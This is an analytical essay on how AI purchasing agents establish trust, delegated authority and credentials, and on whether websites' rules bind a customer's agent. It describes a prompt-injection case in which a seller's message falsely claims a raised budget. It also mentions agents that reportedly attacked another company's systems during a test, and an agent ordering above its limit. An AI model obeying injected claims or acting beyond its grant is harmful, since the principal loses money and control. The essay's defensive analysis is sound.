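People do not follow the rule closely. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011) let participants keep 5 dollars or hand the money to another person for a chance of getting 10 dollars back, a bet that breaks even at 50%. Participants who knew that the chance of meeting a trustworthy person was only 46% were still significantly more willing to risk the money on a person than on a lottery with the same odds. The odds also affected participants' choices more in the lottery. The rule is therefore better as an instruction for a purchasing agent than as a description of human trust. An agent that copied people's habits might take bets that its principal would lose on average.

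### What a deposit changes

Now suppose a seller leaves a refundable deposit of 150 euros with the marketplace. If the part is sound, the seller gets the money back. If it is bad, the marketplace gives the money to the clinic, whose loss falls from 300 euros to 150. The clinic then gains on average when

200 × *p* − 150 × (1 − *p*) > 0

With the deposit, the clinic's agent should buy if it thinks the probability of receiving a sound part is above 150/350, or about 0.43. If it thinks the chance is even, it should buy only with the deposit, because on average it would gain 25 euros with the deposit and lose 50 euros without it.

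The deposit also affects the seller. On the earlier figures, the seller earns 100 euros from an honest sale and 300 from selling a useless part. The table shows how deposits of different sizes would affect both sides if the marketplace always recognised a bad part.

| Deposit (euros) | Chance of a sound part the clinic needs | Seller's profit on a useless part (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 300 |
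| 150 | 0.43 | 150 |
| 200 | 0.33 | 100 |
| 250 | 0.20 | 50 |
| 300 | 0 | 0 |

A deposit of 150 euros makes the purchase safer for the clinic, but a seller that cares only about this sale still earns more by cheating. Such a seller earns more by being honest only if the deposit is above 200 euros. Even then, a fraudster with no sound parts to sell could profit from useless ones until the deposit reached 300 euros.

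Whether the deposit creates trust depends on how trust is defined. If trust is the clinic's willingness to depend on the seller, the deposit increases it, as any guarantee would. If trust is the clinic's estimate of the probability that the seller will deliver a sound part, a deposit of 150 euros may not change it. A deposit of 250 euros would probably raise it, but only because the clinic expects the seller to follow its incentives.

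Castelfranchi and Falcone distinguish trust in the other agent from trust in the circumstances. An agent needs less trust in its partner when the circumstances are safe, and it can accept riskier circumstances when it trusts its partner strongly. Castelfranchi and Falcone do not think surveillance or contracts replace trust, because the agent then has to trust those arrangements.

The clinic must then trust the marketplace to judge the part fairly and pay. If the marketplace pays in only half of the cases where it should, the clinic's average loss from a bad part is 225 euros and its threshold rises to about 0.53. The deposit therefore replaces some of the clinic's trust in the seller with trust in the marketplace. This is usually a good exchange, since the marketplace handles many sales and the clinic can learn more about it than about a new seller. But the clinic still needs some trust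 in the seller, because it would lose 150 euros on a bad part even if the marketplace did everything right.

### Trust in sellers and trust in rules

*Trust in multi-agent systems* (Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings, 2004) divides the whole field in a similar way. Individual-level trust consists of an agent's beliefs about how honest or cooperative another agent is. System-level trust comes from rules that force participants to behave well. The clinic's estimate that a seller has an even chance of sending a sound part is an example of individual-level trust, while a marketplace rule that every seller must leave a large deposit is a source of system-level trust.

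According to Ramchurn and colleagues, an agent can form its beliefs about others from its own dealings with them, from what other agents report, or by reasoning about their motives. They describe a simulation by Wu and Sun of learning from direct dealings, in which seller agents competed for contracts. When the other agents always cooperated, sellers learned to exploit them. The other agents then learned to cooperate first and then copy the seller's last move. This made exploitation unprofitable, and the sellers began to cooperate too. But this learning took many encounters, and the clinic may buy this part only once in several years.

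A set of rules can deserve trust in one respect but not in another. In an auction with rising bids, everyone hears the offers, so the auctioneer cannot secretly change them. But the auctioneer cannot count on bidders to reveal how much the goods are worth to them, because each only needs to bid slightly more than the last offer.

Ramchurn and colleagues see the two levels as complementary. When rules cannot guarantee good conduct without making the system less efficient, agents need their own judgement. For example, a marketplace could require sellers to deposit 300 euros for every 300-euro part, but small honest sellers might not have the money. Where agents know too little to judge each other, rules can reduce the uncertainty.

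It is debatable whether system-level trust is trust at all. Ramchurn and colleagues define trust as a belief that the other party will keep its word or return a favour when it could gain by not doing so. If the rules remove that temptation, the clinic trusts the rules and doesn't need to trust the seller in this sense. Castelfranchi and Falcone consider it arbitrary to limit trust to cases where someone is tempted, because two partners with the same goal still depend on each other's competence, and either could fail. Castelfranchi and Falcone's broader definition suits software agents better, because a language-model agent can order or send the wrong part without anyone gaining from it.

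### Whether a program can trust

Some philosophers would say that none of this is really trust. Richard Holton, drawing on P. F. Strawson, argued that people who trust someone are ready to feel betrayed if that person lets them down, while people who merely rely on something are not. A customer may be annoyed when a vending machine keeps their money, but the machine has not betrayed them.

The objection applies to software agents on both sides of the relationship. The clinic's agent cannot feel betrayed, and no one could reasonably resent the seller's agent. The two agents would therefore only rely on each other, however elaborate their calculations. Chandrasekharan mentions a related example from Lagenspetz, in which a squirrel comes to the same tree every morning. Someone who watches it can predict its arrival, but no trust develops between them, because Lagenspetz holds that trust requires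 a shared life and not just observation.

Marsh offered a partial answer. In his example, a tired woman asks her husband to cook and he refuses, which hurts more because they are close. Marsh thought a program could represent this by lowering its trust by a larger amount when someone close refuses a request. A program can do this, but Holton's argument concerns the attitude behind the behaviour, and a larger drop in a number does not show that the program has that attitude.

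Jeff Buechner and Herman Tavani accept that Holton's account is difficult to extend to artificial agents, so they turn to the philosopher Margaret Urban Walker's idea of "default, diffuse trust". This is a background expectation that people and institutions will do what they should. Someone who puts money in a bank has this expectation without thinking of any particular employee, so it can also cover a bank or a marketplace in which programs do some of the work.

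Tavani (2015), in *Levels of trust in the context of machine ethics*, uses their model to argue that people can have trust relationships with artificial agents, at levels that depend on how autonomous the agents are, how much the people risk, and whether they deal with the agents directly. This account is useful for the clinic's staff and their agent, but less so for two programs that deal only with each other, because it relies on people to supply the expectations about what the others should do.

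Mariarosaria Taddeo's reply addresses dealings between programs more directly. In her account, an artificial agent trusts another when it judges the other trustworthy enough, based on the other's past performance, and so delegates a task to it without supervision. This trust does not require feelings. It lets the first agent reach its goal with less effort.

Holton's supporters could answer that what Taddeo calls trust is well-founded reliance. They seem right about what people ordinarily mean when they say a friend broke their trust. But Taddeo and the computer scientists need a word for a judgement that guides delegation, and their definitions identify that judgement clearly enough to use. The clinic's agent should require a probability above 0.6 whichever side is right.

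The dispute matters more for sanctions. Chandrasekharan argues that threats of prison and exclusion work on people partly because prison is unpleasant and exclusion is shameful, and so would not work on a robot. This is somewhat too strong, because a program designed to maximise sales would treat exclusion as a loss even if it felt no shame. But a language-model agent may not respond this way, which is another reason to penalise its principal. Chandrasekharan also thinks that problems of trust between agents reduce to problems of trust between people, who are ultimately accountable for what the agents do.

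The distinction also affects how the clinic's staff should react when something goes wrong. They might reasonably feel betrayed by a firm that knowingly let its agent sell useless parts. But an apology from the agent should not restore their trust, because the program may produce the same polite text after every complaint. They would do better to ask whether the firm has changed the agent or paid for the damage.

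### Language models' reasoning about trust

The beliefs that Castelfranchi and Falcone say trust depends on are hard to program by hand, because somebody has to define in advance what counts as evidence of competence or willingness. A language model might be able to judge this from ordinary conversation. *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?* (Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study of this idea with GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Mixtral and Gemma 2.

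Each model received a definition of trust based on Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory, which the researchers summarised as willingness, competence and safety. It then read five successive conversations between a fictional professor and a student who wanted to do a doctorate with him. After each one, the researchers asked what each person's goal was, how much trust there was between them, and how the trusted person could increase it. They gave the model a summary of its previous answer so that it could follow the relationship over time.

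GPT-4o's answers fit the story. It described trust as early-stage after the first meeting and growing when the student came back with better ideas. In the fourth conversation, the student had missed a second deadline without asking for help, and the professor questioned his research ability. GPT-4o described the relationship as strained and the professor's trust in the student's competence as fragile, but noted that the professor was still offering support.

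The model also made a factual error after the first conversation, when it stated that the professor had asked for a clear methodological approach, which he had not mentioned. Debnath and colleagues concluded that people should treat such models as sources of advice and not of absolute truth. A similar mistake could be expensive for the clinic if its agent wrongly reported that the seller had offered a warranty.

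Five conversations between one invented pair are too few to estimate how often the models make mistakes. The models were also given the definition, so the test mainly measured whether they could apply it. Debnath and colleagues found that their third question did not make clear whose trust they meant, and some models answered for only one of the two people. All four models came out in 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

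The clinic's agent would also face a harder task. The professor said openly that he was disappointed, and the story included the student's missed deadlines, whereas a dishonest seller would leave out its failures and write whatever made it look competent and willing. In a second part of the study, Debnath and colleagues had models play the professor or the student and plan actions that would build trust. An honest seller could use the same skill to explain itself to a new customer, but a dishonest one could use it to write a more convincing offer.

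## Authority to act for someone

Suppose the clinic's agent decides that one seller is trustworthy enough and sends it an order for 300 euros. The agent is a stranger to the seller, so the seller wants to know whether it has the authority to buy for the clinic. If the seller ships the part and the clinic then denies ordering it and gets its money back, the seller loses the 200 euros it spent to supply the part.

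That question combines three others:

- Who is the agent? A key and a certificate might show that a particular software company runs it.
- Whom does it act for? The same company's agent might shop for a clinic in the morning and for a hotel in the afternoon.
- Does this act lie within what that principal granted? The clinic may have authorised one pump part for up to 400 euros, but not a yearly service contract.

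A reliable answer to one of these tells the seller little about the others.

### When an act counts

An order changes what the clinic and the seller owe each other. Anyone can send the words, but they create an obligation only if the rules give the sender that power. Jones and Sergot (1996), in *A Formal Characterisation of Institutionalised Power*, analysed such rules with a "counts as" relation. Within a particular institution, one act by a particular agent counts as another act. A marketplace might have this rule:

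```
A registered agent signs an order
   counts as
its principal places the order
```

Power in this sense differs from permission and from practical ability. A priest whose bishop has forbidden him to marry a couple may still have the power to marry them. If he performs the ceremony, he has disobeyed, but the couple are married. A passer-by is able to say the same words, but the couple would not be married as a result.

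Suppose the clinic's agent signs an order for 600 euros although its limit is 400. The agent was able to sign the order but not permitted to, and whether the clinic owes the 600 euros depends on the marketplace's rules. Under the rule above, the clinic has to pay and can complain to whoever runs the agent. If the marketplace recognises only orders within a registered limit, no order exists, and a seller who ships the part does so at its own risk. This second rule protects the clinic better, but it is fair to sellers only if they can easily check the limit.

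Outside a marketplace, the law determines who is responsible for an agent's acts. *The Civilization Framework* (Liu, 2026), a proposal for communication between people's personal agents, cites two US statutes on electronic transactions and a 2024 United Nations model law on automated contracting, all of which attribute an automated agent's acts to the person who deploys it. The clinic therefore cannot refuse to pay merely because a program placed the order. It might still argue that the seller knew about the 400-euro limit, and then somebody has to prove who told which agent what. Liu thinks the law is fairly clear about responsibility and that this kind of evidence is the difficult part.

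### From names to credentials

Computer systems traditionally used a certificate to link a key to a name, and a list to look up what that name was allowed to do. This works for a firm that knows its staff, but a seller has no entry on its list for an agent it has never dealt with. The seller can verify the agent's name and still not know what the agent may buy.

In *Decentralized Trust Management*, Blaze, Feigenbaum and Lacy (1996) proposed that the recipient of a request check only whether the credentials sent with it show that it complies with the recipient's policy. For example, a seller might accept orders of up to 1,000 euros from any key that a registered clinic has authorised to buy parts, so the agent's name doesn't matter. They called this approach trust management, although it involves no estimate of how anyone will behave.

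A stadium ticket works in a similar way. The attendant at the gate checks the ticket but not who bought it, so the buyer can give it to a friend, and a thief can use it too. Many agents now carry digital credentials with the same weakness. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns about bearer tokens, which work for anyone who obtains a copy. People often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. The usual remedy is to tie the credential to a key. The agent must then prove it holds the matching private key each time it presents the credential, so a stolen copy is useless without that key.

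### What a grant contains and how a seller checks it

At a webinar in November 2026, Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank separated three legal concepts. Representation is the basis on which someone acts for another, a mandate is a defined grant of authority, and delegation passes that authority on. According to Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*, she also listed what every grant should record. Applied to the pump part, her list would give something like this:

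```
principal:       the clinic
granted by:      the clinic's purchasing manager
agent:           holder of key 7F3A
permitted act:   order one part for pump model P-20
limit:           400 euros in total
acts alone:      yes
valid until:     10 December 2026
status:          ask the clinic's server
may pass on:     price requests and reservations only
signed:          the clinic's key
```

The principal and the person who makes the grant appear separately because a principal such as a clinic needs a person to sign for it. The seller may need to know that this person was entitled to sign.

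The seller can check the grant in four steps.

1. It verifies the signature on the grant with the clinic's certified public key, which reveals any change to the terms.
2. It makes sure that it is dealing with the agent named in the grant. The agent signs its order, and the seller checks that signature against key 7F3A.
3. It compares the order with the permitted act and the limit. An order for a service contract fails here, even at 50 euros.
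4. It looks at the expiry date and asks the clinic's server whether the clinic has withdrawn the grant.

Web agents can already do something like the second step. HTTP Message Signatures, an IETF standard from 2024, describes how to sign chosen parts of a web request so that the receiving server can check them. Few agents sign their requests. ChatGPT Agent does, but its signature identifies OpenAI rather than the clinic. A signed request helps a seller work out who the agent is, but the seller still needs the grant to answer the other two questions.

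NIST thinks existing standards are a good start. OAuth 2.0, which many websites use, lets people give an application limited access to an account without sharing their password. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests makes the permission more precise, so it could cover a single payment of 300 euros to one seller instead of payments in general.

According to Eichholtzer, a service can keep its own record of who may act for whom, ask an authoritative outside source, or accept a signed document that the agent brings. Finland's Suomi.fi e-Authorizations is one such outside source. Online services can ask it in real time whether somebody may act for another person or organisation. A signed document is more convenient because the service can check it without a connection.

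But a document cannot show what has happened since the clinic signed it. Suppose the agent presents the same grant to two sellers and orders a 300-euro part from each. Both orders are below 400 euros and both sellers' checks succeed, yet the clinic has spent 600. Enforcing a total requires a running count, kept for example by the clinic's bank or its own server. Withdrawal also requires an up-to-date record, because a seller who only reads the document will honour a grant that the clinic cancelled an hour ago. Short expiry dates reduce this problem but do not remove it.

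### Passing authority on

If the clinic's agent engages a second agent that specialises in pump parts, it should give this helper less authority than it has itself, for example permission to reserve a part for up to 350 euros but not to pay for it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, propose applying the principle of least privilege to every such handover, which means that an agent passing on a task must restrict the permission to the resources the task needs.

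The seller then has to read the whole chain of grants and take the strictest term at each point. If the helper engages a third agent and writes a limit of 900 euros into the new grant, the third agent's limit is

min(400, 350, 900) = 350 euros.

The 900 has no effect, because nobody can pass on authority they do not have. Likewise, the chain permits only the acts that appear in every grant, and it expires on the earliest expiry date in any grant.

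Narrowing each grant is not enough if an agent engages several helpers at once. Two helpers that can each reserve a part for 350 euros could together commit the clinic to 700. The agent must either divide its 400 euros between them or make both count their reservations against a shared running total.

A chain also makes it harder to decide who is liable for a mistake. Under the proposal, the clinic would hold its own agent's operator liable, and that operator would seek compensation from the helper's operator. Tomašev and colleagues worry that responsibility could disappear in a long chain, since nobody can expect the person at the start to audit every agent further along. They suggest "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal to renew its authority. Few operators would accept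 unlimited liability in return for a small commission on a cheap part. Most would probably stop and ask, which protects the clinic but takes up its staff's time.

### A seller's message about 900 euros

Now suppose a seller's reply states that the clinic has approved 900 euros for this order and that the agent should accept the part with a service contract and pay today, although nobody at the clinic has approved any of this.

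A person in a purchasing department would probably notice that sellers do not set the clinic's budget, but a language-model agent might not, because it reads the seller's reply in the same text as the clinic's instructions. Developers can label the reply as coming from outside, but the model may still treat the sentence as a new instruction instead of a claim. This would be a case of prompt injection.

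Norm Hardy described an older form of the problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A compiler was allowed to write files in a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. The directory also held the system's billing records. Users could choose where the compiler put some of its output, and one user named the billing file. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the records.

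Hardy's compiler was a deputy because it used authority that others had given it. It was confused because it used the operators' authority to carry out a request from a user who lacked that authority. The clinic's agent is in the same position when it uses the clinic's spending power to carry out a seller's request. Prompt injection is worse in one respect, because it can change a language-model agent's goal, whereas the compiler still compiled as intended and only wrote to the wrong place.

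The agent's valid credential does not show whether the clinic raised the limit or the seller invented the approval. The agent holds the clinic's key, and its signature on an order for 900 euros establishes only that this key signed the order. The seller's four checks do not help either, because a seller that wrote the false sentence has no reason to reject the resulting order.

The check therefore has to take place somewhere that neither the seller nor the language model controls. The clinic's bank, or an ordinary program in front of its payment account, could compare each order with the signed grant and refuse one for 900 euros, as the intermediary in an electronic institution would. If the clinic wants to spend 900 euros, it signs a new grant. A sentence in an email cannot replace that grant, just as supplying a file name should not have given the compiler's user access to the billing records.

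NIST's design principles of October 2026 take a similar approach. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that stopping a confused deputy requires a combination of measures, including minimal privileges, keeping what an agent may do separate from what it decides to try, and always making the same access decision for the same request.

Such a program limits the damage but does not prevent the confusion. A seller could still persuade the agent to pay 400 euros for a part available for 300, or to choose a useless part over a sound one, because both orders would be within the grant. The clinic can narrow the grant further, for example by naming the approved sellers, but then it loses some of the benefit of an agent that can search for itself.

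It also helps if the agent can check what others tell it. Liu tested one frontier model on versions of 53 questions, for a total of 1,908 trials, some of which included an incorrect answer from another source. The model adopted the incorrect answer in 54.2% of trials when it saw that answer before responding and could not verify it, but in only 4.2% when it had full means of verification. Liu calls the results exploratory because a planned check on the model's use of tools failed. The questions also were not about spending limits. Still, the large difference is a reason to give a purchasing agent direct access to the clinic's current grant, so that it can check claims about the budget instead of judging them by how plausible they sound.

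The agent could instead ask a member of staff when it is in doubt, which works if it asks rarely. NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them, and attackers already exploit this habit by flooding people with login requests until they accept one. It is also risky for an agent to ask for a password, since it could then act as the user without any grant. The clinic's agent should ask about the 900 euros because the amount exceeds its limit, but it need not ask before each price enquiry.

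### What identity systems could establish in late 2026

Eichholtzer's webinar also covered how well existing public systems answer the questions a government service should ask before it lets an agent act.

| What the service has to establish | World Bank rating |
|---|---|
| Who the person approving the action is | Strong |
| On whose behalf the agent acts | Partial |
| Whether somebody may represent a company | Weak |
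| Whether this action lies within the agent's authority | "To be built" |

These ratings are an expert's judgements about public infrastructure, not measurements, and they probably leave out large differences between countries. But they correspond to the three questions a seller has about the clinic's agent. Governments have spent years on identifying people and much less time on recording what those people have authorised. The weak rating matters for the clinic because administrative records are often the only proof that its purchasing manager may act for it.

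Some governments have begun using agents to provide services without waiting for the missing parts. Biometric Update mentions a service in Abu Dhabi that renews businesses' trade licences before they expire, and one in Ukraine that lets citizens request income certificates by chat. Such a service can work without general proof of authority if the government both runs the agent and keeps the records, whereas a seller dealing with a stranger's agent does neither.

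The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, is trying to prepare common standards. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* called in 2025 for technical measures to track and limit chains of delegation. At an ITU workshop in June 2026, Fayad (2026) said there was still no record that survives each handover between agents and shows what acted, for whom and under what authority. In July, ITU (2026) announced a focus group on trust and identity for humans and AI agents.

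The group's terms of reference state that "identity alone is insufficient". They list a study of the properties that a grant of delegated authority should have as one possible project, and exclude agent communication protocols, the governance of AI and the content of national digital identities. The group cannot issue binding standards, so it passes its results to other bodies that can. It planned its first in-person meeting for 30 November in Paris. The Next Web (2026) pointed out that the ITU does not enforce its standards either, and that companies may have established their own practices by the time the group finishes.

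In the United States, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026) opened a NIST consultation in February on how organisations should identify agents and control what they do. It drew more than 600 responses. An August post, based partly on those responses, describes common bad habits, such as people giving an agent their own password or a key that never expires. A service then has no way to distinguish the person's actions from the agent's. The post gives no figures for how widespread each habit is.

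*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October and set out the ten principles. In outline, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it; its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to withdraw; and it should leave a record that it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards do not fully meet all ten. By November it had published a summary of the comments and was taking further feedback with no fixed deadline.

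Some specialists think the need for new standards is exaggerated. IDPro's *Assembly Required* argues that an agent is just another program that needs an identifier, credentials and permissions, which the industry already provides at enormous scale, so the remaining task is to assemble existing standards. This is convincing for agents inside one company, where a single administrator can issue every credential. The OpenID Foundation's *OIDF presents at ITU-T workshop on digital ID and agentic AI* also considers existing frameworks adequate within one organisation, but says the difficulty arises when authority passes through networks of connected agents. The World Bank's ratings suggest a further gap that no technical format can close, because somebody still has to keep reliable records of who may act for which company.

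Better identification would not prevent every kind of harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an internal test. Investigators found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. OpenAI was running the agents itself, so it already knew whose they were. William Zhang of the World Bank wants operators to monitor agents individually and as a group, and to be able to suspend them.

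### Letting authority grow with a record

A fixed limit treats a new agent and a proven one alike. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead propose graduated authority. An agent with little or no record would face strict constraints, such as a cap on each transaction and mandatory human oversight. As its record improved, the cap would rise and oversight would decrease. If its reputation suddenly fell, automatic "circuit breakers" would cancel its permissions, including any it had passed on.

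In their design, the clinic could also set a different threshold for each task. It might let an agent with a good record order bandages, but not medicines, without supervision. They do not think a good record should be enough for work with serious consequences, such as healthcare. An agent would get access only for the immediate task, and sometimes only after a person approved it.

The idea is sensible, and most employers treat new staff in a similar way, but how fast the limit should rise is less obvious. An agent that has placed 50 orders without an error may still be fairly unreliable, since one that makes an error in 5.8% of its orders has about a 5% chance of getting through 50 without one. If the clinic takes 5.8% as a cautious estimate and each error costs the whole limit, it should allow for an average loss per order of about 23 euros at a limit of 400 euros, and about 230 euros at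 a limit of 4,000. To bring the loss at the higher limit down to 23 euros, the clinic would need to see about 500 orders without an error. On this measure, the limit should grow no faster than the number of error-free orders.

Even that may be too generous, because the calculation assumes that future orders will resemble past ones. Tomašev and colleagues note that an agent can improve its record by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks. They suggest replacing the single score with signed statements about particular skills, so that 500 orders of bandages would not qualify an agent to buy an X-ray machine. A company can also replace the language model behind an agent overnight. The agent's name, key and record stay the same, but the record describes the old model's behaviour. A cautious clinic that learned of the change would lower the limit.

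Rivals could also misuse the circuit breakers. The proposal itself lists false complaints by competitors among the dangers to a reputation system. If a fall in reputation automatically cancels an agent's permissions, a rival could file enough false complaints to stop the agent and its helpers from working. Temporarily reducing the agent's limit and giving it a chance to respond would be safer for honest agents than cancelling their permissions, but it would leave a dishonest agent active for longer.

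*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes a design and supports it largely with research on human organisations. It reports no trial showing that graduated authority reduces losses. The design probably suits tasks that an agent performs often and whose results somebody can check soon afterwards. Buying the pump part, which the clinic needs once in several years, would add almost nothing to an agent's record.

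### Traceability, privacy and exclusion

Everyone who checks a grant learns something from it. If the clinic's agent shows its grant to all three sellers, they learn that the clinic has a broken pump and will pay up to 400 euros. A seller that had been asking 300 euros might then ask 390, so the spending limit that protects the clinic from its own agent could cost it 90 euros.

The clinic can avoid this by not showing sellers the whole grant. Its bank could compare the order with the limit and tell the seller only that the order is valid. The bank would still see everything, as it does with most payments today. A zero-knowledge proof would be more private, because it shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Tomašev and colleagues discuss using such proofs to check an agent's work on confidential data, and the same technique could show that a price is below a hidden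 limit. They concede that the proofs add delay and require more computation. That may not be worthwhile for a 300-euro part.

Privacy matters more when the principal is a patient buying equipment for an illness. A record of what each agent did and for whom would help resolve disputes, but it would also detail people's purchases, and somebody could steal it or demand access to it. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab hopes that agents can be robustly authenticated and audited without sacrificing any privacy. That may be possible for a single purchase, but over many purchases, even a record without names can reveal who somebody is if it uses the same identifier each time.

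Liu proposes that the two sides negotiate how much to disclose, up to an accountable level at which an agent reveals the person responsible for it. The clinic's agent could ask for prices without naming the clinic, then name it only when placing an order. Or a marketplace could keep the clinic's name and release it only in a dispute. A pseudonym alone would give the seller much less protection, especially if the buyer can get a new one for free.

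Strict identification can also shut people out. The World Bank advises public services to accept only agents they can verify and to keep a register of trusted ones. This makes impersonation harder, but a small developer may not be able to afford the admission tests, and a clinic in a country with a poor business registry may be unable to prove who represents it. Some websites already block agents. The bank also wants services to keep a non-digital route for people who cannot or do not want to use an agent. That would help a citizen applying for a benefit more than a clinic whose supplier sells only online.

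Tomašev and colleagues fear that safety could become a luxury good, leaving poorer users to rely on agents whose work nobody verifies. They want a minimum level of reliability for everyone, but do not explain who would pay for it.

It seems best to require more proof of authority when the possible damage is greater. A supplier of radioactive material should know exactly who is buying and who authorised the purchase. The pump seller risks only the 200 euros that the part cost it. If a marketplace holds the clinic's payment until the part arrives, the seller is fairly safe without learning the clinic's name, its manager's name or its spending limit.

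## Whether a website's rules bind a customer's agent

Suppose one of the three sellers forbids automated agents in its terms of use. The clinic has given its agent a signed grant to buy the part, but that grant covers only what the agent may do on the clinic's behalf. The clinic cannot grant permission to use the seller's website, because the site belongs to the seller. However, the clinic's purchasing manager could order the part by hand from the same page in a browser, and companies disagree about whether the manager may send an agent instead.

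### The two arguments

The customer's argument has three premises:

1. The customer may read the page.
2. A tool that acts for someone may do whatever that person may do.
3. The agent is a tool that acts for the customer.

If all three are true, the agent may read the page, and a ban on agents makes no sense because the agent, like a pair of reading glasses, only helps the customer read.

The website owner argues from different premises:

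1. Permission for a person does not extend to every instrument that person might use.
2. Automated use changes the load on the site, its security and its revenue.
3. The owner sets the terms on which others use the site.

On this view, the agent needs permission from the website's owner as well as from the customer, because an owner who lets customers use the site may still forbid them to use it through an agent.

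Much depends on whether owners may set any terms they like. If they may, they don't need to justify their terms. If the terms have to be reasonable, the owner must show that the particular tool causes a problem with load, security or revenue.

### Three tools

A screen reader, which reads a page aloud to a blind customer, fits the customer's argument well. It works at the customer's pace on a page the browser has already loaded, so it adds no load to the website and gives nobody else the customer's password. The customer may skip some advertisements, as other customers do when they look away. The owner's power to set terms must have some limits, because otherwise owners could ban screen readers. Few people would accept such a ban, and disability law in many countries restricts it.

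Suppose the clinic's agent checks a seller's price every minute without logging in. The clinic may make any one of these requests, but hardly anyone would make 1,440 of them a day. On the server from the earlier example, which needs half a second per page, this agent uses 12 minutes of server time a day, and 120 such agents would use all of it, leaving none for customers. So the claim that a tool may do whatever its user may do is true of each request but not of the total. But a person who reloaded the page every minute would burden the server just as much, so the load justifies limiting everyone's requests, not banning agents. Lost advertising revenue is a separate complaint, because a site earns little from showing advertisements to a program, even one that makes few requests.

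An agent that logs in and buys puts little load on the server, and the seller makes a sale. Security is the bigger problem. A customer who hands over a password lets the agent do anything the account allows, such as change the delivery address or spend loyalty points. The seller cannot tell whether the customer, the agent or a thief is using the account. The customer accepted the seller's terms when opening the account, so the seller can appeal to a contract, whereas someone who reads a public page may not have agreed to any terms.

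Some acts also lose their purpose if a program performs them alone. An airline passenger can declare that their bags contain no explosives, but a program that ticks the box without asking the passenger has not checked whether this is true. Even if the program did ask, the airline would not know that it had. Reagle (1999) noted a similar problem in *Agent*, with an experimental system in which people's agents would agree on privacy terms with websites. The website would not know whether a person had actively considered the agreement.

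### From a mailing list to a courtroom

Robot authors were already debating the question in the 1990s. In October 1996, someone on a mailing list asked at what point an agent needs to follow robots.txt, referring to programs that could let ordinary users query several search engines at once, as the service Cyber411 did for them. Selberg (1996), in *Re: agents ignoring robots.txt*, replied that such tools were not abusive in themselves, and that anyone who used them to send abusive numbers of queries could also do so without them. Because programs could easily fake their names, he wanted people to deal with abuse through email and discussion. He feared that the alternative, authenticating users, would become a "rat hole". Selberg had helped build a similar service, MetaCrawler, so he was partly defending his own work.

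A few years later, the auction site eBay went to court instead. Bidder's Edge collected listings from eBay and other auction sites so that people could search them together. In 2000, a federal judge in California ordered Bidder's Edge to stop crawling eBay without permission while the case continued. He found that eBay was likely to win its claim of trespass to chattels, which means interference with movable property such as computers. Bidder's Edge used only a small share of eBay's capacity, but the judge worried that other companies would do the same if he allowed it.

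According to eWeek's *No Bots Allowed!* (2001), the judge relied partly on eBay's use of robots.txt, which eBay had compared to a no-trespassing sign. The companies later settled and Bidder's Edge closed its web service, so no higher court ruled on the reasoning. The decision supports the owner's argument about load, since a hundred crawlers may cause harm even if one does not, but it gives less support to the claim that owners may set any terms they like. Bidder's Edge was also building a service for many users, unlike an agent looking for one part for one clinic.

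Koster, who had proposed robots.txt in 1994, told eWeek that the file was meant only to give robots information. He accepted that owners could use it to curb abuse, but he thought that keeping robots away from pages anyone could read threatened the openness of the internet.

### What the makers of agents promise

The companies that make personal agents now take opposite positions in their own documentation. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reports these policies for requests that a user starts:

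| Company and program | Does robots.txt apply? | Date of the change or clarification |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT-User | It may not | 9 December 2025 |
| Anthropic, Claude-User | Yes | 25 February 2026 |
| Google, Google-Agent | Generally not | 20 March 2026 |

OpenAI removed wording about ChatGPT-User's compliance with robots.txt. Anthropic confirmed that all three of its bots respect the file. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine and a browser, takes the same position as OpenAI.

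Google and OpenAI both reason that an agent need not follow robots.txt when a person asked for the page. TollBit's *Google Just Told the Web What's Coming* (2026) explains the comparison with browsers, which do not check robots.txt, so an agent browsing for a user should not have to either. TollBit has an interest in the dispute because it sells websites tools for charging bots, but it credits Google for being open. Google-Agent identifies itself and uses published network addresses, so a website that dislikes the policy can recognise and block it.

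TollBit objects that agents and crawlers will soon be hard to tell apart. A user who asks for the best deal on a laptop might set off visits to 50 review sites. If the clinic's manager told an agent to check a price every minute for a year, that one instruction would lead to 525,600 requests. A person's request shows that somebody wants the result, but not how much load the visits put on the server. A better rule would exempt a few requests made soon after a person's instruction and treat repeated automatic visits as crawling.

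Some owners now block agents instead. According to PPC Land, Cloudflare, whose network protects more than a fifth of web domains, blocks agents by default from pages with advertisements on new domains, because an advertisement signals that the owner wanted a person to see the page. This makes sense for a news site, but a seller of pump parts may be happy to take an order from anyone's agent.

### Cloudflare, Amazon and Perplexity

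In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its crawler. Cloudflare had set up new sites that disallowed all bots and found that Perplexity could still answer questions about their contents. Perplexity replied that its programs were agents, not crawlers, because they fetched pages in response to users' questions. It also claimed that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's. The first reply repeats the customer's argument, and even if it is right, it does not explain why a program would need to hide its name. The second would answer the charge of disguise, but outsiders cannot easily check it without both companies' traffic records.

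In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, a browser with an assistant that can log in to customers' Amazon accounts and buy things. Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* explains that the assistant sends screenshots from the customer's computer to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity compared this to a browser filling in a customer's address. Amazon answered that Perplexity's servers were directing the assistant, so its actions were Perplexity's own.

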